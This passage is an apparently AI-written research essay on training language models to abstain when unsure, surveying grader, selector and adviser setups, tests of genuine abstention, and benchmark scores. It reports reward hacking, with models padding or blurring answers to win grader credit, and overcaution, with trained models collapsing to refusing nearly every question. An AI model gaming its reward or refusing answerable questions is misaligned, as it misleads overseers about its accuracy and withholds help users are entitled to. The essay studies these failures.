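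The agent learned to ask questions on almost every vague request and rarely on precise ones. Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience work with it on real bugs. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and people thought the number of questions was about right in 79%. They rated it 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the untrained model and 3.79 for GPT-5. But it solved barely more problems than the untrained model (71% against 70%). Some people complained that it asked generic questions or kept repeating itself when they didn't have the details it asked for. It also asked real people more questions that took effort to answer than the untrained model did, so the simulated users had only roughly reflected what people find easy to answer.

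## Using a second model as grader, selector or adviser

Besides playing the user, a second model can serve as a grader, selector or adviser. A grader marks the model's answers during training, and its marks become the reward. A selector decides whether to show or withhold each answer. An adviser responds to the first model's questions, much as a search engine does. A grader's mistakes can do more harm than a selector's. A selector that approves a wrong birthday for a chemist lets one bad answer through, but a grader that makes the same mistake thousands of times teaches the model to invent birthdays.

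### Grading free text

A simple program can compare a date with a reference answer, but it will reject "the Big Apple" if its list of accepted answers contains only "New York City", and it can't grade a whole paragraph. Many trainers therefore use a language model as the grader. Some graders rely on their own knowledge, while others also read retrieved pages.

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) compared several such graders. For their own method, they collected up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance. When the model writes a response, a program finds the eight passages most similar to it, and Qwen3-32B checks the whole response against them. The reward is 1 if Qwen3-32B finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Another grader, VeriScore, splits the response into claims, and the reward is the share of claims that the passages support. Chen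 and colleagues also tried a general judge that rates overall quality from 0 to 10.

The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The last column is the score on AlpacaEval, in which another model compares responses for overall quality.

| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
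| Share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The general judge made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the answer's score by only 0.1, because the score depended mostly on detail.

Much of the all-or-nothing reward's effect on short answers came from abstention. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the model abstained on 55.2%. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. Wrong answers still outnumbered right ones, so always abstaining would have scored higher at λ = 1.

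An abstention contradicts nothing, so it gets a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. Answering can therefore never have a higher expected reward than abstaining, so the answer threshold is 100%. The KL anchor helped keep the model answering, and the researchers stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. With a weaker anchor, the model wrote very short, uninformative responses. Che and colleagues' results suggest that with longer training, the model could have ended up refusing every question.

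### Credit for vague wording

A model can raise its share of supported claims by adding true facts that nobody asked for, or by replacing a risky detail with something too general to be wrong, such as "She was born in Europe" instead of a date. Chen and colleagues' model did both when they used VeriScore as the reward, which explains much of the fall in its quality score. Asking the all-or-nothing grader for a rating from 0 to 10 didn't help, because the model learned which styles earned high ratings. Gao and colleagues had a similar problem with short answers, when vague replies could pass as either correct answers or abstentions.

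The all-or-nothing reward gives no extra credit for padding, since every added claim is another chance to fail. But it accepts any claim that the passages don't mention, so an invented detail about an obscure person can get the full reward. VeriScore makes the opposite mistake by counting a true claim as false if the search finds no support for it.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) measured these errors in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* When they checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 points. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The team also found that the reward in FactGRPO, a published method, rose with the number of true but irrelevant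 claims in a biography. Their own short run with that reward didn't produce such padding more often than other methods did, so they showed that the reward favours padding but not that a model learns to exploit this.

Grading errors also move the answer threshold τ. Suppose a grader marks a share a of right answers wrong and a share b of wrong answers right. An answer with probability p of being right then passes with probability p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when

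p > (τ − b)/(1 − a − b).

At λ = 4, a grader that rejects 10% of right answers raises the confidence threshold for answering from 80% to 89%, while one that accepts 20% of wrong answers lowers it to 75%. At λ = 9, a grader that rejects 10% of right answers makes abstaining at least as good as answering, even when the answer is certainly right. Estimating both error rates on hand-labelled answers before choosing λ is therefore worthwhile.

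### Grading the reasoning

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses a grader to check the model's reasoning as well as its answer. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into individual facts and checks each against reference text for the question. The share of supported facts becomes part of the reward. The model also gets 2 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, and gains or loses a point for format. The points for answers alone are equivalent to an error penalty of λ = 2.

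On 300 SimpleQA questions, this training reduced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's wrong answers from 234 to 173, while its right answers stayed at five. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have removed almost as many errors and kept three or four of the right answers, so the result doesn't show that the model had learned which answers to withhold. The plain three-way reward did nearly as well, with 183 wrong answers and four right ones.

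Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 SimpleQA questions. It declined 93.0% of them, compared with 10.2% for the starting model, and its right answers fell from nine to two. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because that score counted only the questions it answered. When the team repeated the training, four runs ended with the model refusing about 97% of questions or more. The run that avoided this combined an imitation stage with a low learning rate. A formatting error in the released code had halved the number of facts that reached the grader, but fixing it didn't prevent the high refusal rates.

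They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of five factuality methods, including KnowRL, and found no substantial gain over the untrained model. They used smaller training budgets than the original papers and trained each method once, so larger runs might do better.

### Reading the reward from a model's internal state

Checking every claim with a large model and a search engine is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes as a cheaper source of rewards. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to label claims in long answers as supported or invented, then trained the probes to predict those labels from the internal activity of Gemma 3 12B.

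When a probe flags a claim, the model has to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and that score is the main part of the reward. These probes read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text, so the model in training can't raise its reward by altering its own internal activity. It could still learn to write text that the probes wrongly score highly.

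With the whole system and the best of 32 repairs chosen each time, Gemma made 58% fewer false claims. Ten points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting repairs while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the repairs themselves. The untrained Gemma made roughly 31% fewer false claims with the same monitoring and inserted repairs, so a large part of the benefit didn't require reinforcement learning.

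Without inserted repairs, the trained model made about as many claims as before, so it hadn't become more accurate just by claiming less. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with $344,000 using Gemini. The probes also chose better repairs than Gemma's written ratings did, by nearly 15 percentage points with 256 candidates. Gemma's internal activity therefore contained information about its errors that its written ratings did not reflect. But the probes missed 44% of the false claims, and Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final marks, so the evaluation would not have caught a mistake that Gemini made consistently.

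In a smaller experiment, *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, kalomaze trained a model to doubt questions about invented researchers, taking the reward from a frozen Qwen3-8B. In early runs the model also started to deny knowing real researchers. kalomaze fixed this by balancing questions about real and invented researchers and by rewarding scores typical of good responses instead of the highest possible score.

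### A selector that decides what to show

A selector can improve abstention without changing the model that writes the answers. Terven and colleagues tested one alongside reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. Their selector was another copy of Qwen3-14B with a small set of additional trained weights. The original model wrote four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and the selector learned to predict from the question and answer alone whether each answer would match a reference. The researchers calibrated its scores on 500 other questions. The system shows an answer only if the selector's predicted probability of a match is above the answer threshold.

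They compared this with a simpler filter, in which the original model judges whether its own answer is true and the result is calibrated on the same 500 questions. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector raised coverage on new TriviaQA questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. The next table shows the results for each threshold. Utility uses the τ form of the reward, in which always abstaining scores zero.

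| Questions | Threshold | System | Coverage | Selective risk | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65% | Filter | 40.2% | 23.0% | +0.048 |
| | | Selector | 40.9% | 16.2% | +0.077 |
| | 85% | Filter | 0.1% | 0% | 0.000 |
| | | Selector | 20.9% | 11.3% | +0.008 |
| NQ-Open | 65% | Filter | 21.2% | 63.2% | −0.060 |
| | | Selector | 14.7% | 45.7% | −0.016 |
| | 85% | Filter | 0.2% | 100% | −0.002 |
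| | | Selector | 4.3% | 33.8% | −0.008 |

Nearly all of the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the filter showed only two of 2,000 answers. The 65% threshold gives the fairer comparison because both systems answered about the same number of questions. The selector made fewer errors there. It beat the filter in all three training runs, and the 99% interval for its average gain in utility was 0.010 to 0.026. Refitting the filter's score to the selector's 8,000 training labels produced no gain, so the selector must have learned to use information that the score didn't contain.

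On NQ-Open, the selector ranked answers better than the filter, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65. However, Terven and colleagues had calibrated its probabilities on TriviaQA, and the probabilities were too high for the new questions. At the 65% threshold, only 54% of the answers it showed were right. Always abstaining would have scored higher than the selector at both thresholds. Recalibrating on some NQ-Open questions might have helped, but the researchers left the calibration unchanged to test whether it carried over.

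The researchers' manual review showed that strict marking explains part of the poor result. ChatGPT proposed labels for 150 responses and one person checked them all, counting 104 right answers, 19 wrong ones, 24 abstentions and three unclear cases. Exact matching had rejected 40 of the right answers but accepted no wrong ones. Correcting these marks hardly changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA (from 0.0183 to 0.0180) and still left its utility on NQ-Open just below zero. Earlier in the project, the researchers had tested a language model as an alternative grader, but they didn't use it because it gave the intended verdict in only 44 of 56 test cases, below their 90% standard.

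The inconclusive reinforcement learning comparisons tested three changes: using larger groups of responses, showing each question with several thresholds, and matching the reward to the stated threshold. Each change slightly raised average utility on TriviaQA, but the direction of the effect varied between runs and every 99% interval included zero. All four versions still did much better than the untrained model with the same prompt. Their utility ranged from −0.027 to +0.009, compared with −0.141 for the untrained model, and their selective risk ranged from 22% to 31%, compared with 43%. In the earlier phase, training Qwen3-14B with an error penalty also gave 0.17 higher utility on TriviaQA than training it with a right-or-wrong reward.

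These results don't rule out teaching abstention with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning runs used only 504 questions, whereas the selector trained on 2,000, and the model had to answer within 32 tokens without reasoning first. Exact matching also marked some right answers wrong during training, which matters most at high thresholds, and these went up to 90%. Still, someone with a similar budget has good reason to try a selector first. One selector run took about 40 minutes, plus the time to prepare the answers, compared with about two hours for a reinforcement learning run. Once deployed, however, the selector adds a scoring step to every answer.

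### Passing a question on

Withholding an answer needn't end the attempt. Mohamadi and colleagues arranged the models from their penalty experiments in a cascade, from the most cautious to the least. The λ = 10 model tries each question first. If it abstains, the question goes to the λ = 5 model, and so on until one of them answers. On MATH, this gave the following results:

| System | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Average queries |
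|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 model alone | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 1 |
| Cascade from λ = 10 to λ = 1 | 88.5% | 4.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |
| Cascade from λ = 10 to λ = 0 | 90.0% | 0.1% | 10.0% | 1.58 |

The full cascade came close to the 91.1% accuracy of a majority vote over 16 answers, with about a tenth as many queries. But the last model added 1.4 percentage points of right answers and 3.1 of wrong ones, so it helps only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the reward for a right one. The shorter cascade had almost the same utility at λ = 1 as the λ = 1 model alone.

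These models all started from the same network and differ mainly in caution, so none is a stronger adviser in the usual sense. On the logic puzzles, asking the λ = 1 model again whenever it abstained worked better than the cascade. With up to 64 attempts, the model got 92.5% right and about 7% wrong, while the cascade got 88.1% right and 11.5% wrong.

Asking a model the same question many times suits puzzles that all have answers, but it is dangerous for questions that have none. If a model invents a name for the first woman on Mars 5% of the time and otherwise abstains, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 64 attempts will produce an invented name.

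### Learning when to consult a stronger model

More thinking can't supply a fact that a model lacks. In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) interrupted models during failed attempts at hard problems and inserted either a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, let me double-check", or relevant information from a stronger model. The information helped far more than the prompt at points where every sampled continuation had failed. Smaller models reached such points more often and used the information less effectively.

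The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B to ask for help. It first imitated attempts that had failed without help but succeeded after a query, then had 80 steps of reinforcement learning. The model could choose among three advisers of increasing strength and price. The advisers never saw the original problem, and a program rejected queries that copied it, so the model had to work out what it was missing. A right answer earned 1 point minus a charge based on cost, and a wrong answer earned nothing regardless of cost.

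On 1,158 hard problems, the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right rose from 21.2% to 46.0%. A single attempt was right only 16.9% of the time. The training taught the model to ask for help, but the reward gave it no credit for abstaining when that help wasn't enough.

Two other methods find training cases by comparing the models. *RelayLLM* (2026) sorts questions into those the small model can solve, those that need the large model and those neither solves, and uses a different reward for each. *Sibyl* (2026) replays the small model's failed attempts and looks for steps where the large model would have acted differently and changed the outcome.

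A system can decide when to consult an adviser without relying on the model's assessment of its own work. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) paired Gemini 3 Flash, which did the work, with an adviser, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in *Ask Your Advisor*. A small separate controller decided when to consult. It used only the stage of the task, whether the latest output showed an error and whether the adviser had already helped, which gives 24 possible situations. It learned the value of consulting in each situation from a reward for eventual success on the task, minus a penalty for each consultation.

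On a set of software repairs, Flash alone succeeded 18.0% of the time at a total cost of $11, and Pro alone succeeded 62.0% of the time at $46. With the controller, the pair succeeded 48.0% of the time at $22. Across three kinds of task, the controller balanced success and cost better than prompting the models to decide when to consult, or consulting at random about as often. Sowietzki and colleagues treat making good use of the advice as a separate problem.

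### What an aligned second model would add

Suppose the second model is aligned, meaning it is honest and tries to help. As a grader, it would mark a vague reply as vague even if the scoring rules gave it credit. It would also flag claims it couldn't verify, so the trainer could leave them out of the reward instead of training on a guess. As a selector, it would report its real confidence in an answer. If the first model asked for the name of the woman who walked on Mars, an aligned adviser would point out that no woman has. These responses require understanding what the trainer or user wants, which a fixed scoring formula can't do.

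An honest selector can still miss errors that come from misconceptions it shares with the first model. Suppose the first model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the selector catches 80% of the errors, leaving four. If both models have learned the misconceptions behind 10 of the 20 errors, the selector will approve all 10 and catch eight of the others, leaving 12. Terven and colleagues' selector shows that a copy of the same model can catch many errors, but we can't expect it to catch a falsehood that nothing in the network distinguishes from a fact. A second model with different training data, or with access to documents, is more likely to catch it.

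Yang and colleagues found that search agents often abandoned correct answers after reading passages that simply stated a false one. A confident adviser could have the same effect, even if it was not designed to mislead. If the adviser is not right often enough to clear the answer threshold, the first model should abstain unless it has other evidence. A model trained with a reliable adviser may never learn to do this. Training could include cases in which the adviser is wrong, as EchoSpec includes false passages, and reward the model for checking the advice against the documents.

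Reinforcement learning amplifies a grader's mistakes, because it makes any response that earns an undeserved reward more common. Even an honest grader can misjudge unusual phrasings, and the answering model will tend to learn the phrasings that the grader wrongly rewards. Training amplifies a selector's mistakes less if nobody trains the answering model on the selector's choices.

A third model could check the second, but it would need checking too. At some point the trainer has to compare the models' verdicts with something outside them, such as documents, experiments or careful human judgement. Human judgement is also imperfect, and the two people who labelled claims for Amatya and colleagues agreed on only 78% of them. If reviewers check 30 randomly chosen answers that the second model approved and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of its approved answers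 are wrong. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, they would need to check about 300 and find no errors. They should sample rejected answers separately, since a grader that approves only right answers may still reject many right ones.

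## Checking that the behaviour is real and carries over

Suppose a trained model gives the capital of France, says "I don't know" when asked for the obscure chemist's birthday, and scores well at the intended error penalty. It may have learned to recognise when its answer is likely to be wrong. But it could get the same scores by learning to say "I don't know" to any question about an obscure person, or to abstain whenever the prompt offers the option. What it learned will affect how it behaves when users ask about other things.

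A model that refuses questions because of a cue in their wording can seem to know its limits. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 784 questions about famous facts, obscure facts and events after its training data ended. The model refused 147 questions, all about the later events, and nearly all the questions about those events named a year. It refused none of the 153 obscure questions and got about two thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong Best Actor winner at the 1968 Oscars. A test with only famous facts and later events would have missed these errors.

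A tester can separate the two explanations by changing the conditions:

| Test | A model that recognises its ignorance | A model that has learned a phrase or a cue |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects | Abstains mainly where it would be wrong | Abstains nearly everywhere or nowhere |
| Reworded questions | Gives the same response if the meaning is the same | Follows the wording |
| Penalties absent from training | Abstains more as the penalty rises | Ignores the penalty |
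| Facts newly taught or withheld | Answers only the questions it can now answer | Treats both groups alike |
| Forced answers after abstaining | Is usually wrong | Is right about as often as when it chose to answer |

### New subjects and new wording

Results on new subjects have been mixed. RLCR's calibration only partly carried over, while the FEVER training and Terven and colleagues' selector did poorly on other datasets. *Abstain-R1* reports better results on PopQA and on questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian tradition that training text rarely covers. On PopQA, the model refused more of the unanswerable questions and only modestly more of the answerable ones.

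More abstention on a new subject could also reflect a general reluctance to answer. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained reasoning models with ten updates on a single unanswerable problem, using the models' own attempts instead of a labelled dataset. This matched or beat training on the full dataset in tests that included history and graduate-level science. One problem can't teach a model which historical facts it lacks, so the training must have either made the models act on something they could already detect or made them more cautious about everything. The only way to tell which is to also test the models on answerable questions from the same subjects, as was done here.

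A more precise test changes as little as possible between the two versions of a question. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) asks each multiple-choice question twice, once with the right option and once with a wrong option in its place, and lets the model abstain both times. A model that abstains because Arctic science looks difficult will do so about equally often in both versions.

The wording of a refusal is weaker evidence that the behaviour is real. Human reviewers for *SEAT* (2025) preferred "I do not know who wrote Harry Potter" to a bare "I don't know", because it showed the model had understood the question. But a model can learn to restate any question in this form, so this check is more useful for catching empty refusals than for confirming real ones.

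### Facts taught and withheld

A tester can also change what the model knows, for example by inventing 100 chemists, teaching the model the birthdays of 50 and asking for all 100. A model that recognises its ignorance should answer for the 50 it was taught and abstain on the rest. If it has instead learned to refuse questions about obscure chemists, it will abstain on all 100. The teaching may also lead the model to invent the other 50 birthdays, because learning new facts can weaken abstention, the problem *SEAT* tries to solve.

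Withholding a document works in a similar way. Kadavath and colleagues' model became more confident about the rodeo question when given the relevant article, so its confidence should fall again when the article is removed.

Questions about invented people and things are convenient because nobody can have written about them. But according to *PhantomBench* (2026), it is still unclear whether a model's behaviour on these questions predicts its behaviour on questions about rare, real ones. A good test set therefore needs both kinds of question.

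### Penalties the model hasn't seen

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. When the prompt stated an answer threshold of 75%, the models abstained on an average of 20% of questions. Adding one line, which told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", raised that to 91%. But with the line in place, the models did not adjust properly to the threshold. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it.

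One of Moon's checks tests whether a model's decisions are consistent, without measuring its confidence. If a model declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure to answer, it should also decline when it needs to be 90% sure. Without the added line, one version was inconsistent in this way on 40% of the questions.

To test whether the models responded poorly to the threshold only because they couldn't estimate their chances of being right, Moon showed them a candidate answer, told them the probability that it was right and asked whether to give it. They still barely responded to the threshold, scoring 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it exactly.

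Training helped only a little. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow two stated thresholds, but it didn't follow others consistently, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A version trained on four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but it failed a test Moon had fixed in advance, mainly because too many of its decisions broke the rule it was trained on. Anyone who trains a model on stated penalties should therefore leave some penalties out of training and use them for testing.

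Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, using recalibrated P(True) scores. This guarantees that raising the threshold never increases the number of questions the model answers, but it doesn't guarantee good decisions. With scores calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA at a threshold of 75%, the method did worse than offering the model "I abstain" as an option.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) varies the level of caution requested in the prompt, then measures whether the questions the model refuses are ones it can't answer correctly.

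### Making the model answer anyway

After a model abstains, a tester can remove the option to abstain and ask again, as Che and colleagues did with their collapsed model. If the forced answers are correct less often than the answer threshold requires, the model was right to abstain.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on three recent commercial models in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. The models had to judge whether a conclusion was true or false given some premises, and every problem had an answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time and their accuracy fell by about 20 points. Without that option, the models got about 66% of the problems they had answered "Unknown" right, compared with 50% for guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions reflected a bias rather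 than an inability to answer.

That conclusion depends on the error penalty, λ. A model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest will get about two thirds right. At λ = 1, it would give up 0.32 points per problem by abstaining on every problem. At λ = 4, it would lose points by answering them all, so abstaining is better unless the model can tell which third it knows.

Ling and colleagues also replaced "Unknown" with random words such as "Cerulean", and the models chose those almost as often. In one response, a model called the word a placeholder for uncertainty, so the models may have been unsure and chosen the only option that let them say so. Their explanations are harder to defend, because when asked why they had abstained, they said in at least 94.6% of cases that the problem was unanswerable rather than that they couldn't solve it. On four-option tests of knowledge and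 reasoning, the extra option had little effect.

### What stated confidence tracks

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that when a model is asked how confident it is, its reply predicts what the model will do better than it predicts whether the model is right.

In the first stage of the experiment, each model answered a question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Kumaran tested eight models, four of which reasoned at length before answering, and measured how well the first-stage confidence predicted whether the answer was correct and whether the model later chose to show it. On average, the AUROC was 0.16 higher for the model's choice than for correctness.

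The four models without long reasoning assigned a probability to each option as they chose an answer. After calibration, these probabilities predicted abstention and correctness about equally well, with an average gap of 0.015. They also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

It is unsurprising that confidence predicts abstention somewhat better than correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a certain level, its confidence will predict its abstentions perfectly, however badly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness only about as well as chance, with a median of 0.49.

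Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence partly reflects how ready it is to commit to its answer, separately from how likely it judges the answer to be correct. I don't think this test can show that, because a model that misjudged its answer in the first stage and repeated the mistake in the second would produce the same pattern. Either way, a user who reads the stated confidence as the chance of being right will be misled.

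Kumaran also applied a linear probe to the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B just after the model had answered and before any mention of abstaining. The probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.94, whether the model would later abstain. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity. Shifting the model's activity towards the pattern specific to low stated confidence made it abstain more.

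*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models' decisions stop matching their stated confidence when penalties are high. This is compatible with Kumaran's finding that models withhold the answers they rate lowest, because a model can do that and still withhold far too few answers for the stated penalty.

Kumaran suggests that current training may reward signals of caution without tying them closely to correctness. A trainer should therefore not treat agreement between a model's confidence and its abstentions as evidence that either is accurate. Rewarding that agreement alone could reinforce a mistake they share. RLCR's reward is a better target because it compares confidence with the outcome, but Kumaran didn't test models trained that way. Running the two-stage test before and after such training would show whether the gap closes.

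### Mistaking a familiar name for a known fact

Researchers have found part of the mechanism that turns refusals on and off. Kazei cites two studies from 2025, one of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which internal signals for known people and things suppressed refusals.

In Claude, one group of signals promotes replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find a definitive record". These signals are active by default when a user asks a question, and a familiar name suppresses them. Claude answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognise. When researchers strengthened the signals for a known answer, Claude named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

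The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. When Claude was asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the signals for known names were active, and suppressing them strengthened the signals for declining. When asked about a less famous researcher, Claude said it couldn't confidently name a paper. The explanation is incomplete, because the interventions had to be strong and activating the signals for unknown names didn't make Claude refuse the question about Jordan.

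Gemma 2 already had similar signals for whether a name is familiar before it learned to hold conversations, and later training seems to have put them to use. Reinforcement learning could also teach a model to rely on such signals. If most of the questions a model gets wrong in training involve unfamiliar names, it can get most of the reward by refusing every question about an unfamiliar name. A test should therefore include questions about obscure facts about famous people and easy facts about little-known ones.

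Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B also show that a refusal can be shallow. Pushing the model's internal activity in one direction made every response begin like a refusal, but only about a third ended as refusals, while the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the opening words produced refusals at the same rate. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact, so the direction controlled how the reply began, not what the model knew.

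Other evidence suggests that some abstentions reflect real doubt. *No Answer Needed* (2025) identifies a direction in models' internal activity that predicts whether they will answer correctly. "I don't know" replies lay further towards the incorrect end of that direction than wrong answers did. This pattern would be expected if models abstained when unsure, although a direction that reflects familiarity could produce much the same result.

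### How released models score

The best public record of abstention in released models comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. The models can't search. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so the test measures abstention when models are invited to abstain.

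The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. The score equals 100 times the utility at λ = 1.

Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which differs from selective risk. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%. It therefore got about 49% of all questions wrong (81% of the remaining 61%), for a score of about −10.

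Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the latest scores. Some figures in the next table follow from the others and are approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort), 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

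The top score rose from 4.8 to 67 in about a year, even though in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Most of the improvement came from answering more questions correctly. When Fable 5.2 doesn't produce the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time instead of abstaining. About 87% of the answers it gives are right, which is enough for an answer threshold of 80% but not for one of 90%. At λ = 9, the same responses would score about −29, although the model might abstain more if the prompt stated that penalty.

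Other models have become much better at abstaining. The lowest hallucination rate on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard was 17%, and two versions of Google's Gemini 4 now have a rate of 4%. If such a model got half the questions right, it would get 2% of them wrong. Its score would be 48 at λ = 1, well below Fable 5.2's, but 32 at λ = 9, far above Fable 5.2's. The rate means little by itself, though, because a program that always abstains has a rate of zero. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that probably abstains on most of the questions.

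Developers now have some incentive to improve on AA-Omniscience, because it counts towards Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index. According to Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model scores, accuracy makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations 5%. A wrong guess can therefore lower a model's overall score, which it can't do on most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined.

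We can't tell from the scores how the developers achieved them, so we can't attribute them to reinforcement learning. Even developers of open models differ in how much they disclose about training. Kazei notes that Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a factuality stage, which generates refusals for questions that the model had answered confidently but wrongly. The reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. In Kazei's tests, Llama 3.2 3B's internal signal of correctness also carried over best to new question sets, keeping about 81% of its advantage over simple baselines. The factuality stage may have contributed, but the three models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that.

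### Is a rewarded abstention humility?

A philosopher might object that a model trained in this way has only learned a policy: to output "I don't know" because that reply scored better than guessing, and not, as a humble person would, because it is true.

Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, define the trait as paying proper attention to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. Owning a limitation includes believing one has it, admitting it when appropriate, caring about it and regretting it without hostility. They also distinguish the trait from the virtue. A greedy manager might develop these dispositions because the company promotes humble people, and a student might develop them to get better grades. On this account, both are intellectually humble, but neither has the virtue, because their motive is money or marks rather than truth and understanding.

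The comparison with a rewarded model is imperfect because the manager still wants a promotion while admitting a mistake, whereas a deployed model receives no points for telling a user that it doesn't know. The reward shaped the model's behaviour earlier and need not be its motive now. It is harder to establish whether a model can care about or regret anything, and no abstention score can show this. If it can do neither, it lacks even the trait on this definition, however well it behaves.

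Even so, we can observe much of what Whitcomb and colleagues expect from a humble person. They predict that such a person will admit ignorance more often, pretend to know things less often, seek help, defer to people who know more and hold beliefs with the confidence the evidence merits. In *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, Baehr (2022) argues that owning one's limitations also affects how one treats other people.

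The practical reply to the objection is that users need reliable behaviour, whatever the motive behind it. Motive still matters indirectly, because it helps predict how behaviour might change in new circumstances. The greedy manager, for example, may stop admitting mistakes once the company stops rewarding humility. Moon's models had a similar weakness, as they abstained far less often when the prompt had no line inviting them to. A patient asking about a drug dose won't add that line, so a model for patients has to pass the tests without it.
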